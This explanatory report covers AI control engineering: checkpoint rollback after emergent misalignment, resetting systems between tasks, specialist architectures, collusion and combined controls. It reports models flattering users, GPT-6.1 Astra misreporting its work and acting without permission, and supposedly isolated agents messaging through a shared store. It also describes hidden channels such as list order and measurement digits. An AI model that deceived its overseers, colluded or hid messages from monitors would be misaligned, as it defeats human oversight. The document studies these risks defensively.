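The models had learned 93% of the task on average before the misalignment appeared, so a developer who went back to the last safe checkpoint would usually lose little. But no single stopping step would have been right for all of them. Qwen3-235B was safe until step 24 with one seed and only until step 12 with the other. A team that retrained with a new seed and stopped at the step that worked last time could therefore end up with a misaligned model.

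A checkpoint can also pass the test after the fault has begun. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 720 answers will contain no harmful ones about half the time. Schreiber and Goldstein found a more serious example when they tried adversarial prompts on the models whose training they had stopped early. DeepSeek-V3.1 resisted them about as well as its copy trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version, so its "safe" checkpoint was probably too late to restart from.

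Measurements inside the network might give earlier warning, but the evidence is mixed. *An Emergent Mirage* tracked the size of the gradients and the direction of the weight changes, and found no signal that reliably coincided with the start of misalignment. The weights kept drifting back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a more promising result by Fierro and Roger (2025), who detected misalignment by comparing weight changes with a known misaligned direction, though only in models with about 7 billion parameters.

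Repeating the work with a safeguard may only postpone the problem. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that constrains selected internal features during training to prevent emergent misalignment. The method worked well for one pass through the data, but the misalignment eventually returned when training continued. A team should therefore test the repeated run by training for longer than it plans to train the final model.

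### Rolling back a released model

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

- **Thursday 24 April:** The company began to release the update, and finished the next day.
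- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, staff concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem quickly.
- **Monday 28 April:** They started to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

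Choosing the version to restore was easier than finding the cause, since the previous version had been in use a few days earlier. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a case like this, restarting without the most suspicious change might not be enough, and the team may have to test the changes in combination.

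The company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a release even when it could not measure them precisely.

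A fault found before release does not harm users. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it after the model became worse in two respects, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report. The model was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it carried on with tasks without asking for permission.

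The rollback of GPT-4o was quick partly because users noticed the change within days. Other faults develop across several versions of a model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example, in which models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. They think it may have begun earlier. The rise didn't seem alarming, and they found the cause only after another increase with GPT-5.4.

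The cause was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets staff examined, this reward was higher for answers that mentioned the creatures than for answers to the same problem that did not. The habit then spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI suspects that reusing answers as training data helped it spread, because the examples used to train GPT-5.5 included many that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

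If a team restored GPT-5.5 to its first checkpoint and repeated the training with the same examples, the model would probably start mentioning goblins again, because restoring the weights does not change the training data. The team would have to return to a point before the faulty reward was introduced and also remove the text that earlier models had contributed to the data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. The company removed the reward, filtered its training data, and added an instruction against mentioning the creatures for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool. Those measures were enough for a verbal habit, although the habit returns if someone removes the instruction. If the fault were dangerous, a developer would want to restart from the earlier point with the cleaned data.

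### Starting every task from the same state

The other use of checkpoints is to keep a finished system from changing. Drexler calls this property immutability, and it depends on his distinction between learning and competence. He thought computers made it easy to achieve, because their memory is physically separate and people can clear it. A developer could do so as follows:

1. Fix the weights, standing instructions, tools and software, and record a digital fingerprint of each.
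2. Build a starting image, a complete saved copy of the environment in which the system will work.
3. For each task, create a new environment from this image, with its own accounts and no access to earlier tasks.
4. Supply the task and only the information it needs.
5. Copy out the result through a channel whose size and format the developer has set.
6. Delete the environment, and check the fingerprints again before the next task.

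Drexler pointed out that engineers have ordinary reasons to work this way. A system that starts from the same state behaves more consistently, and its failures are much easier to debug if someone can recreate the conditions that led to them. The system's answers may still vary, because language models usually choose some words at random, but the range of likely answers stays the same. He also argued in 2019 that collusion would be harder for copies without memories, because they could not build up an understanding with each other over many tasks.

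The procedure controls what passes between tasks, but a system can still learn a great deal during a task. A language model with frozen weights can pick up the rules of a new game from its prompt and use them for the rest of the conversation. If a task lasts a month, the system can accumulate a month's information before anyone clears it. The developer therefore has to decide when a task ends as well as what to delete afterwards.

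### Where information survives

Freezing a system requires more than freezing its weights. The table lists the main places where information can remain and what the developer must do about each.

| Store | What it can carry forward | How to clear or control it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Earlier requests, answers and tool results | Begin each task with an empty conversation |
| Memory files | Notes on users, projects and past mistakes | Delete them or restore the original files |
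| Caches | Saved calculations, search results and answers | Keep only entries that come from the starting image |
| Shared workspaces | Files, databases and messages that other copies can read | Give each task a fresh copy and separate permissions |
| Future training data | The system's answers and users' ratings of them | Label them, and record which ones the next version learns from |

Caches are easy to overlook because people think of them as a way to save time. Language models commonly store the intermediate results of processing a text so that they don't have to process it again. The developer can include these results in the starting image if the text is a manual that every task uses, but results derived from one user's letter should be deleted along with the letter.

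Shared workspaces can carry information from one task to the next, and can also let systems running at the same time communicate when they are meant to be isolated. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages through a shared store. A developer should therefore list every place a system can write to, including those not meant for communication, and check which other systems can read them.

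The developer cannot erase some of the traces a system leaves. Nobody can reliably recall an email the system has sent, and if the system publishes a web page, a later copy of the system may find that page with a search engine. It is easier to prevent such traces by limiting what the system can send than to remove them afterward.

Restoring an old version also leaves most of these stores unchanged. If a sycophantic model has written notes that praise a user's bad business plan, the restored model may read them and keep praising it. OpenAI found that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. A thorough rollback would date every memory entry and remove or review those from the affected period.

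### Keeping only the finished products

Clearing everything is wasteful because an engineering system that forgets every design has to solve the same problems repeatedly. In 2015 Drexler proposed a compromise in which the system discards its working state but keeps its products, such as mathematical theorems, digital circuits and mechanical designs, in a "canonical" (standard) form.

Drexler's engineering system has a catalogue for this purpose. One set of components proposes designs and another evaluates them. The evaluators occasionally send a design to a curator, a separate component that stores and indexes designs that are new enough and perform well enough. The system can then look up a design in later tasks instead of working it out again. Drexler compared the catalogue to a growing set of provisional rules of the form "if the problem is like this, use that". The system as a whole learns,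 but the problem-solving components do not change, and people can inspect or delete what it has learned one entry at a time.

Even small entries add up. Suppose the system performs a million tasks and each writes 1,000 bits to the catalogue:

- information retained: 1,000,000 × 1,000 = 10⁹ bits
- size in bytes: 10⁹ ÷ 8 = 125,000,000 bytes, or 125 MB

Each task leaves only 125 bytes, but together the tasks leave 125 megabytes, as much plain text as 250 books of 500,000 characters each. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need 500 million parameters to memorise that much. If the curator accepts only one entry in 1,000, the catalogue retains 125 kilobytes.

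Drexler wanted the entries to be as short and general as possible. One bracket design with the load as a variable can replace thousands of designs for particular loads. The general design takes less space, applies to more problems and is easier to find. It also reveals less about the tasks that produced it, whereas the separate designs might show what each customer was building.

A standard form also removes choices that a system could use to pass on hidden information. A circuit with 20 different components works the same way whatever order they are listed in. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so the choice of order can carry 61 bits of information unrelated to the circuit, or about 7.6 MB across a million circuits. The curator can prevent this by sorting every list by the same rule.

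The system can still choose which design to submit. If it usually has eight equally good ones, each choice can carry 3 bits, so 334 entries are enough to encode the 1,000-bit goal in the earlier example of a compact kernel. The developer could have the system submit all eight and let a fixed rule pick one, but the system might leave some out. The choice of design matters only if the system is trying to send a message and later copies know how to read it.

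The compromise suits mathematics and engineering, where a separate program can check a product and rewrite it in standard form. It works much less well for legal advice or meeting summaries. These have no single correct wording, and the details that make them useful tend to be about particular people.

### Memory and long-running work in 2026

Current products usually keep their weights fixed between releases, but the systems around those weights retain more and more information. ChatGPT can carry memories of a user from one conversation to another. OpenAI also offers developers tools for building systems that retain information, and the site that hosts its developer *Changelog* has guides to several of them. "Conversation state" keeps earlier exchanges available to later requests. "Background mode" lets a long request run without a constant connection, and "compaction" shortens a history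 that would otherwise outgrow the model's context window, so that work can continue. Another guide covers using several agents together.

Developers gain a lot from letting an agent keep memory between tasks. Users do not have to explain their preferences every time, and the agent can work on a project that is too long for a single conversation or avoid an approach that failed yesterday. Memory can also save computation. An agent that reads 50,000 tokens of background on a company's software for each task would read 10 million tokens over 200 tasks. If a 1,000-token note is enough, it reads only 200,000. Developers can get some of this saving without any memory of past tasks by writing the note in advance and putting it in the starting image.

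Continual learning would change a system's weights as it works. This is attractive when a job depends on knowledge that no general training set contains, such as one company's habits. But two copies that have done different work would no longer be the same system, and the results of tests done before release would not apply to either. A fault could start at a different time in each copy, and each copy would need its own checkpoints.

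Drexler expected a different arrangement to win out for practical reasons. Developers would collect data from many copies, train an improved version centrally, test it and then distribute it. Each copy would benefit from the others' experience, as in a fleet of self-driving cars, without modifying itself. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o fits this fairly well. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, based partly on users' ratings. Its experience also shows the main weakness of central learning, which is that a bad update reaches everyone at once.

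The system around the model therefore changes much more than the weights do. This helps developers, because they can read and delete a text note, which they can't easily do with a change to the weights. However, they can't practically read every note when thousands of agents write them all day.

Long-running agents are the hardest case because their usefulness depends on remembering what they have done. A developer can divide the work into stages and start each one from the original state, with a short handover note from the previous stage. A note of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536 can carry at most 16,000 bits, whereas a full history of a million tokens could carry 16 million. A person or another program can check the note before the next stage begins. The agent will sometimes repeat work or lose an important detail, so the developer has to weigh these drawbacks against the risk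 of letting it run without resets.

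## Building broad systems from specialists

Dividing a project into stages limits what an agent carries forward, but the agent still needs the knowledge for every stage. A developer can also divide the work by subject and give each part to a specialist, a system trained and equipped for one bounded domain. A brilliant circuit designer that knows nothing else can solve only a small part of most problems, so Drexler needed a way to combine specialists. He pointed out that engineering teams, market economies and large programs all get broad abilities from narrow parts.

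A developer could go about it like this:

1. List the subtasks and the knowledge each one requires.
2. Train a specialist for each subtask on that knowledge alone. Splitting up a problem is a specialty too, as is explaining the results to a user.
3. Fix the form of the messages between components, such as mathematical expressions or tables of measurements.
4. List every route by which information can travel between components, including shared storage, and close the ones the task does not need.
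5. Test the whole system as well as its parts.

Some tasks, such as translation, don't divide this way because they need broad knowledge in one system. In 2019, Drexler proposed restricting what such systems do instead of restricting their knowledge. For example, a translation system takes in text and returns text, however broad its knowledge of the world.

### An engineering design system

The method suits engineering better, because engineers already divide their work. The appendix to Drexler's 2015 report describes a system that discusses requirements with a user, generates designs, tests them in simulation, explains the results and stores good solutions. Drexler specified the components and most of the messages between them. The last column of the table follows from his description, assuming the developer controls each component's training data and resets its working memory after every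 task.

| Component | What it knows | What it receives | What it should be unable to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation interface | The user's language and preferences, and the terms and diagrams of one engineering field | The user's words and sketches, and explanations to pass back | How the inner components produce designs |
| Specification generator, paired with an explanation generator | How informal requirements correspond to physical quantities | Annotated diagrams, tables of requirements, and results to explain | The rest of the conversation |
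| Design generators | Materials, parts and design methods | The formal specification, scores for earlier attempts, and catalogue entries | Who wants the design and why |
| Evaluators | Physical constraints and measures of performance | Candidate designs, the specification and simulation results | Who wants the design and why |
| Simulation server | Physics, such as fluid flow and mechanical stress | A design and the conditions to simulate | What the user asked for |
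| Curator | How to compare and index designs | Designs that the evaluators send | The conversation that led to a design |
| Catalogue | Only its stored designs | New entries from the curator, and searches | Anything the curator leaves out |

Suppose a hospital manager wants a quiet pump that can lift 5 litres of water a second to a tank 25 metres up, using a motor of no more than 1 kilowatt. The conversation interface asks about noise and space, then produces a diagram and a table. The specification generator turns these into physical quantities. Lifting 5 kilograms of water 25 metres every second takes 5 × 9.81 × 25 ≈ 1,230 watts even with a perfect pump, so the specification generator flags the motor limit as impossible to meet. The explanation generator describes the conflict, and the conversation interface asks the manager which requirement to relax.

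If the manager accepts a 2-kilowatt motor, the design generators propose pumps and the evaluators score them using the simulation server. The generators revise the best designs, and after many rounds the explanation generator presents a few to the manager. Drexler's 2019 version adds another round of screening that compares each design with competing ones before anyone builds it. He expected real systems to use much narrower components than these, since designing a chip has little in common with designing an aircraft wing.

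The specification can carry less information than any other link between the manager and the design generators. If it consists of 20 numbers with 1,000 possible values each, it can carry about 200 bits. The conversation might be 2,000 tokens long, with a vocabulary of 65,536, and could then carry 32,000 bits. Some information still gets through the specification. For example, a supply of 230 volts at 50 hertz rules out a hospital in the United States. A faulty or hostile specification generator could also encode the hospital's coordinates in the last digits of several measurements. Rounding every requirement to a standard size would remove most of the capacity for such hidden messages.

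### How far a boundary control reaches

Drexler argued that controls at one component's boundary also constrain the rest of the system, because a component cannot pass on information it lacks. This is another case of the data-processing inequality. If a second component gets information about a withheld fact only through the first, it cannot have more information about that fact than the first does.

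But a component often receives messages from several others, and those messages together may reveal something that no single message does. Suppose a map has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and a secret site occupies one of its million squares. One component has only the row and another has only the column. Each has about 10 of the 20 bits needed to locate the site, which leaves 1,000 squares to search. A third component that receives both the row and the column can identify the exact square.

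Abilities combine in a similar way. Experiments have shown that people can complete harmful tasks by using several models together, even when each model seems safe alone and none would complete the task by itself.

To judge what a component could learn, the developer has to trace every route that leads to it and consider all the sources together. In the engineering system, most messages go both ways, so nearly every component can indirectly influence nearly every other. The narrow message formats provide most of the protection. Testing every combination of components also soon becomes impractical. Ten components form 1,013 groups of two or more, and a large system might have hundreds of components.

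### Matching tasks to specialists

A system with hundreds of specialists needs a way to choose between them. Drexler suggested representing both tasks and services as vectors, which are lists of numbers that neural networks already use to represent words and images. Training would place each task close to the services that can perform it. For vectors of length 1, a common measure of closeness is

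cos(t, s) = t₁s₁ + t₂s₂ + … + tₙsₙ,

where t is the task and s is the service. With two dimensions, a task at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 against a service at (1, 0) and 0.6 against one at (0, 1), so the system would choose the former. Real systems use hundreds of dimensions. Drexler cited the Chinese company Alibaba, which was already searching this way through billions of products and customers.

The same records could help people monitor the system. In Drexler's example, a program that organises food production could call on services for cooking and delivery without raising concern, but a request to a service that synthesises nerve poisons should set off an alarm. Nobody would need to understand how any of the services work. But a general model can do many things without calling on another service, so its requests reveal much less about what it is doing.

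### Modules that developers can remove

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, used a similar matching method in a language model made of separately trained parts. They wanted organisations to be able to contribute to a model without sharing confidential data, and to withdraw their contribution later. They built the model as follows:

1. They trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of general web text.
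2. They collected seven further datasets to stand in for private ones: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts.
3. For each dataset, they copied part of the public model to make a new "expert" and trained it on 50 billion tokens. The original stayed fixed beside it, so each expert learned to work with the same partner.
4. They gave each expert a vector based on the average of its documents, and adjusted it during the expert's training.
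5. They joined everything into one model with 37 billion parameters. At each layer, a router compares the text with the vectors and uses the four best matches among the eight experts, including the public one.

A developer can leave out a dataset by deleting its expert and the matching vector, without retraining. In a smaller version with four experts, training the experts without the fixed partner from the third step lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8, so specialists built in isolation may work together badly.

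The table compares the full model with its parts. The middle column gives the best score among seven models, each trained further on just one of the datasets.

| Test | Public model | Best single specialist | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 68.7 | 64.7 | 70.8 |
| Broad academic knowledge | 55.9 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
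| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Poetry writing | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 41.8 | 52.4 |

The combined model is far more versatile than any specialist, but a little worse than the best specialist at mathematics, programming and poetry. Shi and colleagues say it improves on the public model by 41%, although its average score is only about 24% higher.

Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and left its performance on unrelated tasks about the same. This is good evidence that developers can separate what a model learns from different datasets. But removing an expert does not necessarily remove an ability. The public model scored 76.0 on news writing without the news dataset, because it had learned to write from other text. A developer who wanted to exclude a dangerous ability would also have to keep it out of the public model, which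 is part of every version.

Removal can also protect confidential data. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics dataset and checked whether the models could reproduce what followed. The mathematics specialist reproduced 1.6% of the documents and the combined model 0.7%. A model never trained on the dataset still reproduced 0.1%, probably because some openings make the text that follows easy to predict.

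The top row of the table may matter most for safety. None of the seven specialists did better than the public model on the multiple-choice tests, but the combined model did. Testing only the specialists would have missed this gain. The gain is small and harmless, but a dangerous ability could appear in the same way.

### Whether components would collude

Drexler wanted to use some components to check others, which works only if they do not cooperate to deceive people. Many researchers had dismissed such schemes because they expected superintelligent systems to collude. Drexler replied that collusion requires particular conditions, and that developers have ordinary engineering reasons to avoid those conditions.

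| Makes collusion easier | Makes it harder | Why developers might choose the harder condition anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Several proposals give a better choice of answers |
| It works even if some systems refuse | It fails if any system refuses | Any one critic can expose a bad answer |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have different jobs |
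| Repeated decisions that all can observe | Single decisions, mostly hidden from the others | Fixed copies without memory are easier to manage |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Each system needs information only about its own task |

The value of diversity depends on whether the systems fail independently. Suppose a deceptive plan gets through only if 20 critics all approve it, and each critic has a 10% chance of flagging it. If the critics are independent, the plan has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of getting through. If they are copies that always reach the same verdict, that chance is 90%, and adding more copies doesn't lower it.

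Giving every critic a veto can block many good plans. If each of 20 independent critics wrongly rejects 2% of good plans, together they will reject 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, of them. People would then have to review the rejections, and might start to ignore them.

Opponents of this approach think very intelligent systems could cooperate whenever they all stood to gain, even without communicating. Each could predict how the others would reason, and cooperate if it expected them to do the same. Drexler answered that systems able to infer that much would also infer that some of the others were competitors and adversarial judges, and that collusion was risky. He cited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought the argument for robust collusion relied on many unstated assumptions.

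Drexler's case is persuasive for systems that differ. Current models often don't differ much, because they learn from similar web text and from one another's answers, and because many specialists share a base model. Tang and Yen also found that attitudes to harm can pass between different base models through correct answers, which is another reason for caution. The conditions can also fail in practice, as they did with the supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that METR investigated.

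Critics also need some dangerous knowledge. A system that looks for deception has to know about deception, while one that designs pumps does not. The developer has to keep that knowledge away from the design generators and limit what the critics can do beyond giving a verdict.

### Open agencies

In 2023 Drexler developed these ideas into a proposal he called the open agency model. A conventional AI agent forms a plan, judges it and carries it out, all inside one opaque system. An open agency gives these jobs to different systems and to people, and leaves the messages between them open to inspection:

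1. People describe what they want.
2. Several systems propose plans.
3. Other systems predict each plan's effects, look for faults and compare costs and risks.
4. People choose a plan, ask for changes or reject them all.
5. Further systems carry out the plan in steps, while others monitor the results and people can revise it.

An open agency can pursue large goals over a long time, so it is an agent in some sense. Drexler wanted to avoid putting all the planning and power to act into one system.

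The people who choose need honest advice, and Drexler explained in 2019 how the training objective could encourage it. Suppose a plan would be worth 10 units to a client, who would accept it half the time if the adviser described it fairly and 90% of the time if the adviser hid its drawbacks. An adviser scored on results would average 0.5 × 10 = 5 units by being honest and 0.9 × 10 = 9 by deceiving the client. If the score instead measures how well the plan would work once accepted, the adviser scores 10 either way and gains nothing by manipulating the client.

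This removes one incentive to deceive, but companies may create another. Drexler warned that if developers compete for users, people may choose the most appealing adviser over the most accurate one.

### General ability from many parts

The open agency shows how narrow systems could together do nearly anything. Drexler intended this. He wrote that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services means effectively the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with broadly human abilities or better. He disagreed with the assumption that general ability had to belong to a single agent.

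*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats the same possibility as a neglected danger. It proposes a "patchwork AGI hypothesis", in which general ability first appears in groups of agents that are each less than general but have complementary skills. Most safety research assumes that a single general system will arrive first, and so concentrates on testing and aligning individual systems. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the hypothesis and describes how checking each agent can leave the safety of the whole network unassured.

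Drexler therefore agrees with Tomašev and colleagues that general ability can come from a combination of specialist systems. It is harder to tell whether the combination would also behave like an agent with its own goals, but Drexler thought it need not. He argued that an economy of AI services would tend to acquire resources, improve its technology and preserve itself, as the human economy does, because each part has local reasons to do these things. He called these tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and denied that they amount to a single will.

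That distinction may not matter to someone harmed by the result, since an economy can damage a river without anyone intending it. Drexler accepted that coupled services might develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody planned. He found no sharp line between agents and other systems, and called for more research on which architectures produce such behaviour. He still expected this problem to be easier than controlling a powerful self-modifying agent, because developers could change the connections between stable components.

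Tomašev and colleagues would control the connections through a "sandbox economy", a market where agents trade with one another under rules people design, with audits, records of each agent's reputation and human oversight. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes agent economies by whether people design them or they arise on their own, and by how much their boundaries let through to the human economy. High-risk industries might require agents to prove themselves in a sealed economy first. At the other extreme, an unplanned economy with open boundaries is simply AI agents taking part in ordinary business.

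A sealed market resembles Drexler's fixed interfaces on a much larger scale and has the same difficulty. Letting more through the boundary makes the agents more useful, but each opening also lets the system as a whole learn or do something new.

### The economic case for general agents

All this division may be too expensive. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that AI systems which only give advice will lose to agents that act. His economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which describes how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

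speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time taken by the part that improves and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, p is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed.

The pressure to remove people grows as AI improves. Suppose an engineer takes 600 minutes to design a part and a manager takes 10 minutes to review it. Review takes less than 2% of the total time. If an AI system designs the part in 1 minute, review takes 10 of the 11 minutes, and a competitor who skips it can work 11 times as fast. The reviewer may also stop improving the result much. Branwen gives the example of chess teams that combined people and programs. At first the people improved the play, but from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly lost games.

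Users also want results more than advice. For example, a driver would rather have a car that drives itself than a set of directions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that AI companies build agents because customers want them. It adds that developers can't simply choose to have docile tools, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

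Branwen also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run an experiment, look something up or spend longer on a hard problem. A medical trial that can stop or change course as results come in may need far fewer patients than one with a fixed plan, and learning systems can benefit in the same way. He adds a simple proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always act as a tool by only answering.

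The proof doesn't cover the resources needed, though, or whether training would find the best agent. Branwen notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act. He also compares systems that act with systems that advise, which is a different distinction from general versus narrow. A system that flies a drone is an agent, but it needs no knowledge of law or biology.

General models have some advantages over systems built from specialists. A company can train one general model and spread the cost over thousands of uses, whereas every specialist needs its own data, tests and maintenance. Some problems also cross subjects in ways that nobody predicted when designing the interfaces between specialists. Handovers between specialists, which a general model avoids, can also lose information. If each component passes on everything important 98% of the time, a chain of ten handovers does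 so only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

### Drexler's replies and recent evidence

Drexler's services include agents, so he could accept much of Branwen's argument. He expected people to hand over fast tactical decisions to AI systems, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, where a delay can mean losing. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. For urgent decisions, a leader could choose from a short list or approve a rapid-response plan in advance.

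On development effort, he argued that putting every ability into one agent hides the complexity without removing it. Someone still has to develop each ability, and an ability sealed inside a larger system is harder to test and reuse. No single service needs every ability. Specialists can also learn in parallel, which is how human organisations achieve things that no individual could. Users need not notice the divisions, because one service could coordinate the rest and present them as a single assistant.

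He did not claim that people would therefore stop building dangerous agents. In a remark quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that he did not mean "to disregard agent-focused concerns". The post itself argues that anyone who can build well-behaved general systems could probably use the same methods to build badly behaved ones, so this danger is not a good reason to abandon research on tools.

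In 2019 Drexler wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default", and found it hard to imagine one system generalising across the whole range of human knowledge. AI systems have since proved more general than he expected, as he recognised in 2023. Chat products built on general models also increasingly act for their users, as Branwen predicted.

Small specialist models have done well in some areas. VibeThinker, for example, matched a far larger model at competition mathematics, but not at science. Such a model may be much cheaper to run for a company with many similar problems, but it is a poor replacement for a general assistant.

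FlexOlmo offers a more direct comparison. Its four-expert version, with the experts trained separately, had an average score of 47.8, against 46.3 for a similar model trained jointly on all the data with the same amount of computation. The joint model scored 51.5 with about twice the computation and access to the full data. Shi and colleagues also added mathematics and code experts to an existing model. The combined model scored 52.8 but took 2.5 times as much computation to run as a conventional model, which scored 49.8 after further training with the same amount of computation. Dividing a model into modules therefore seems practical, at least at this size. But these modules all depend on a broad public model, so the results don't show that a developer could build the same abilities from parts that each contain very little knowledge.

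Companies are also connecting more agents to one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* mentions new standards such as Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange messages, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data. This looks like Drexler's world of services, except that the agents are often copies of the same general model with different instructions. One copy may act as the designer and another as the critic, but both have all the knowledge the model gained in training.

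When a system's specialists are copies of one general model assigned to different jobs, each copy still has all of the model's knowledge. The developer can inspect the messages between copies, restrict each copy's tools and keep a person in charge of important decisions. But telling a copy that it designs pumps does not stop it from working out that the customer is a hospital, or from using what it knows about biology. To prevent this, the developer would need a specialist that never had the knowledge, and the evidence so far suggests that customers will rarely pay for one unless it is also cheaper, better at its task or the only way to use confidential data.

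## Combining the controls and checking that they held

A system that designs heat exchangers is one of the few products for which a developer could use every control at once. A heat exchanger, such as a car radiator, passes heat from one fluid to another without mixing them. Designing one requires knowledge of physics and a catalogue of standard parts, but not of history, software or people. Customers want good designs, so they would lose little if the system knew only the physics and the parts.

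Its answers are also easy to check. Suppose a factory wants to cool 2 kilograms of water per second from 80°C to 50°C, using cold water that flows the other way and warms from 20°C to 40°C. The exchanger has to transfer 2 × 4,180 × 30 ≈ 251,000 watts. The two streams differ by 40 degrees at one end and 30 at the other, for an effective average of 34.8 degrees. If each square metre of metal transfers 1,000 watts per degree, the exchanger needs 251,000 ÷ (1,000 × 34.8) ≈ 7.2 square metres. An engineer can do this calculation in a few minutes and reject a design with only 3 square metres, without knowing how the system arrived at it.

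### A plan with stopping points

The developer could train a small network from scratch and connect it to customers through a separate interface, as in Drexler's engineering system. The figures in this plan are invented.

| Stage | What the developer sets | Evidence that the control held | Result that stops the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 5 million simulated designs, properties of 50 fluids and lists of standard parts, with no ordinary text | Every file matches a list made in advance, and a second team finds nothing else in a random sample | A file that nobody can account for |
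| Size | 20 million parameters, which can store about 5 MB at 2 bits each | A network half the size designs noticeably worse, so there is little spare capacity | Only a far larger network designs well enough |
| Objective | A score for cost and performance, with a charge for computation and a ten-minute limit | Designs do equally well in a second simulator, written by other people | Scores rise in the first simulator and fall in the second |
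| Distillation | The smallest network that still designs well, trained from new random weights | It learns excluded subjects no faster than an untrained network of the same size | It learns one of them much faster |
| Use | The same saved copy for every job | A repeated job gives the same range of designs before and after 1,000 other jobs | Earlier jobs change the results |
| Connections | 20 rounded numbers in, and one standard table of parts out | A harmless marker planted in a customer's conversation never reaches the designer | The marker turns up in the designer's inputs or files |

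Before training begins, the team should write down which results would make it stop. Once it has spent the money, it will be tempted to find an innocent explanation for a bad result. If it does stop, it can go back to an earlier checkpoint rather than abandon the product.

The customer interface is the weak part of this plan. It has to understand ordinary language, so it would probably use a general model, and few of these limits would apply to it. The developer has to rely instead on the narrow connection between the interface and the designer.

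### Which controls multiply

Drexler asked in 2015 which control measures fail independently, so that the chance of all of them failing is the product of their individual chances. He also asked which are weak alone but powerful together, and which share a cause of failure. The answers depend partly on whether harm requires every control to fail or only one.

Suppose harm requires three controls to fail, and each fails 10% of the time. If they are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that a single cause, with a probability of 5%, defeats all three at once and accounts for about half of each control's failures. For each control to fail 10% of the time overall, it must fail about 5.3% of the time when the common cause is absent. The chance that all three fail is then

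0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5%.

The probability that all three controls fail is about 5%, which is 50 times what it would be if they failed independently. Adding a fourth control with the same weakness would leave it at about 5%, whereas halving the probability of the common cause would halve it.

In other cases, the failure of a single control is enough to let information through. For example, a customer's location could reach the designer through its training data or through a job description. If the controls on these two routes each fail 10% of the time, independently, the location reaches the designer 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. Closing one route achieves little while the other is open, so the controls are much more effective together than alone.

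| Controls | How they combine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data and control of inputs in use | The chances of failure roughly add | Information can enter by either route |
| Choice of training data and a narrow output format | The chances nearly multiply, if separate teams build them | Information has to get in and then get out |
| Size limit and charge for computation | They partly share a failure | Better algorithms let a system do more within both limits |
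| Data filter and final test that use the same classifier | They share a failure | The test misses whatever the filter missed |
| Resets between jobs and checks of saved files, run by the same server | They share a failure | An intruder on the server can defeat both |

Common causes are easy to introduce by accident, often to save money:

- A developer might use one classifier to filter the training data, screen customers' requests and grade the final tests. If it fails to recognise hazardous text in German, the text passes the filter, similar requests pass the screen, and the tests find nothing wrong.
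- A team might start from a general language model instead of random weights. The unwanted knowledge is then present from the beginning, so filtering the later data, teaching a narrow subject and dividing the work among specialists all fail to remove it.
- An error in one simulator can affect the training data, the objective and the evaluation if the team uses it for all three.
- A manager with a deadline might relax several limits in the same week.

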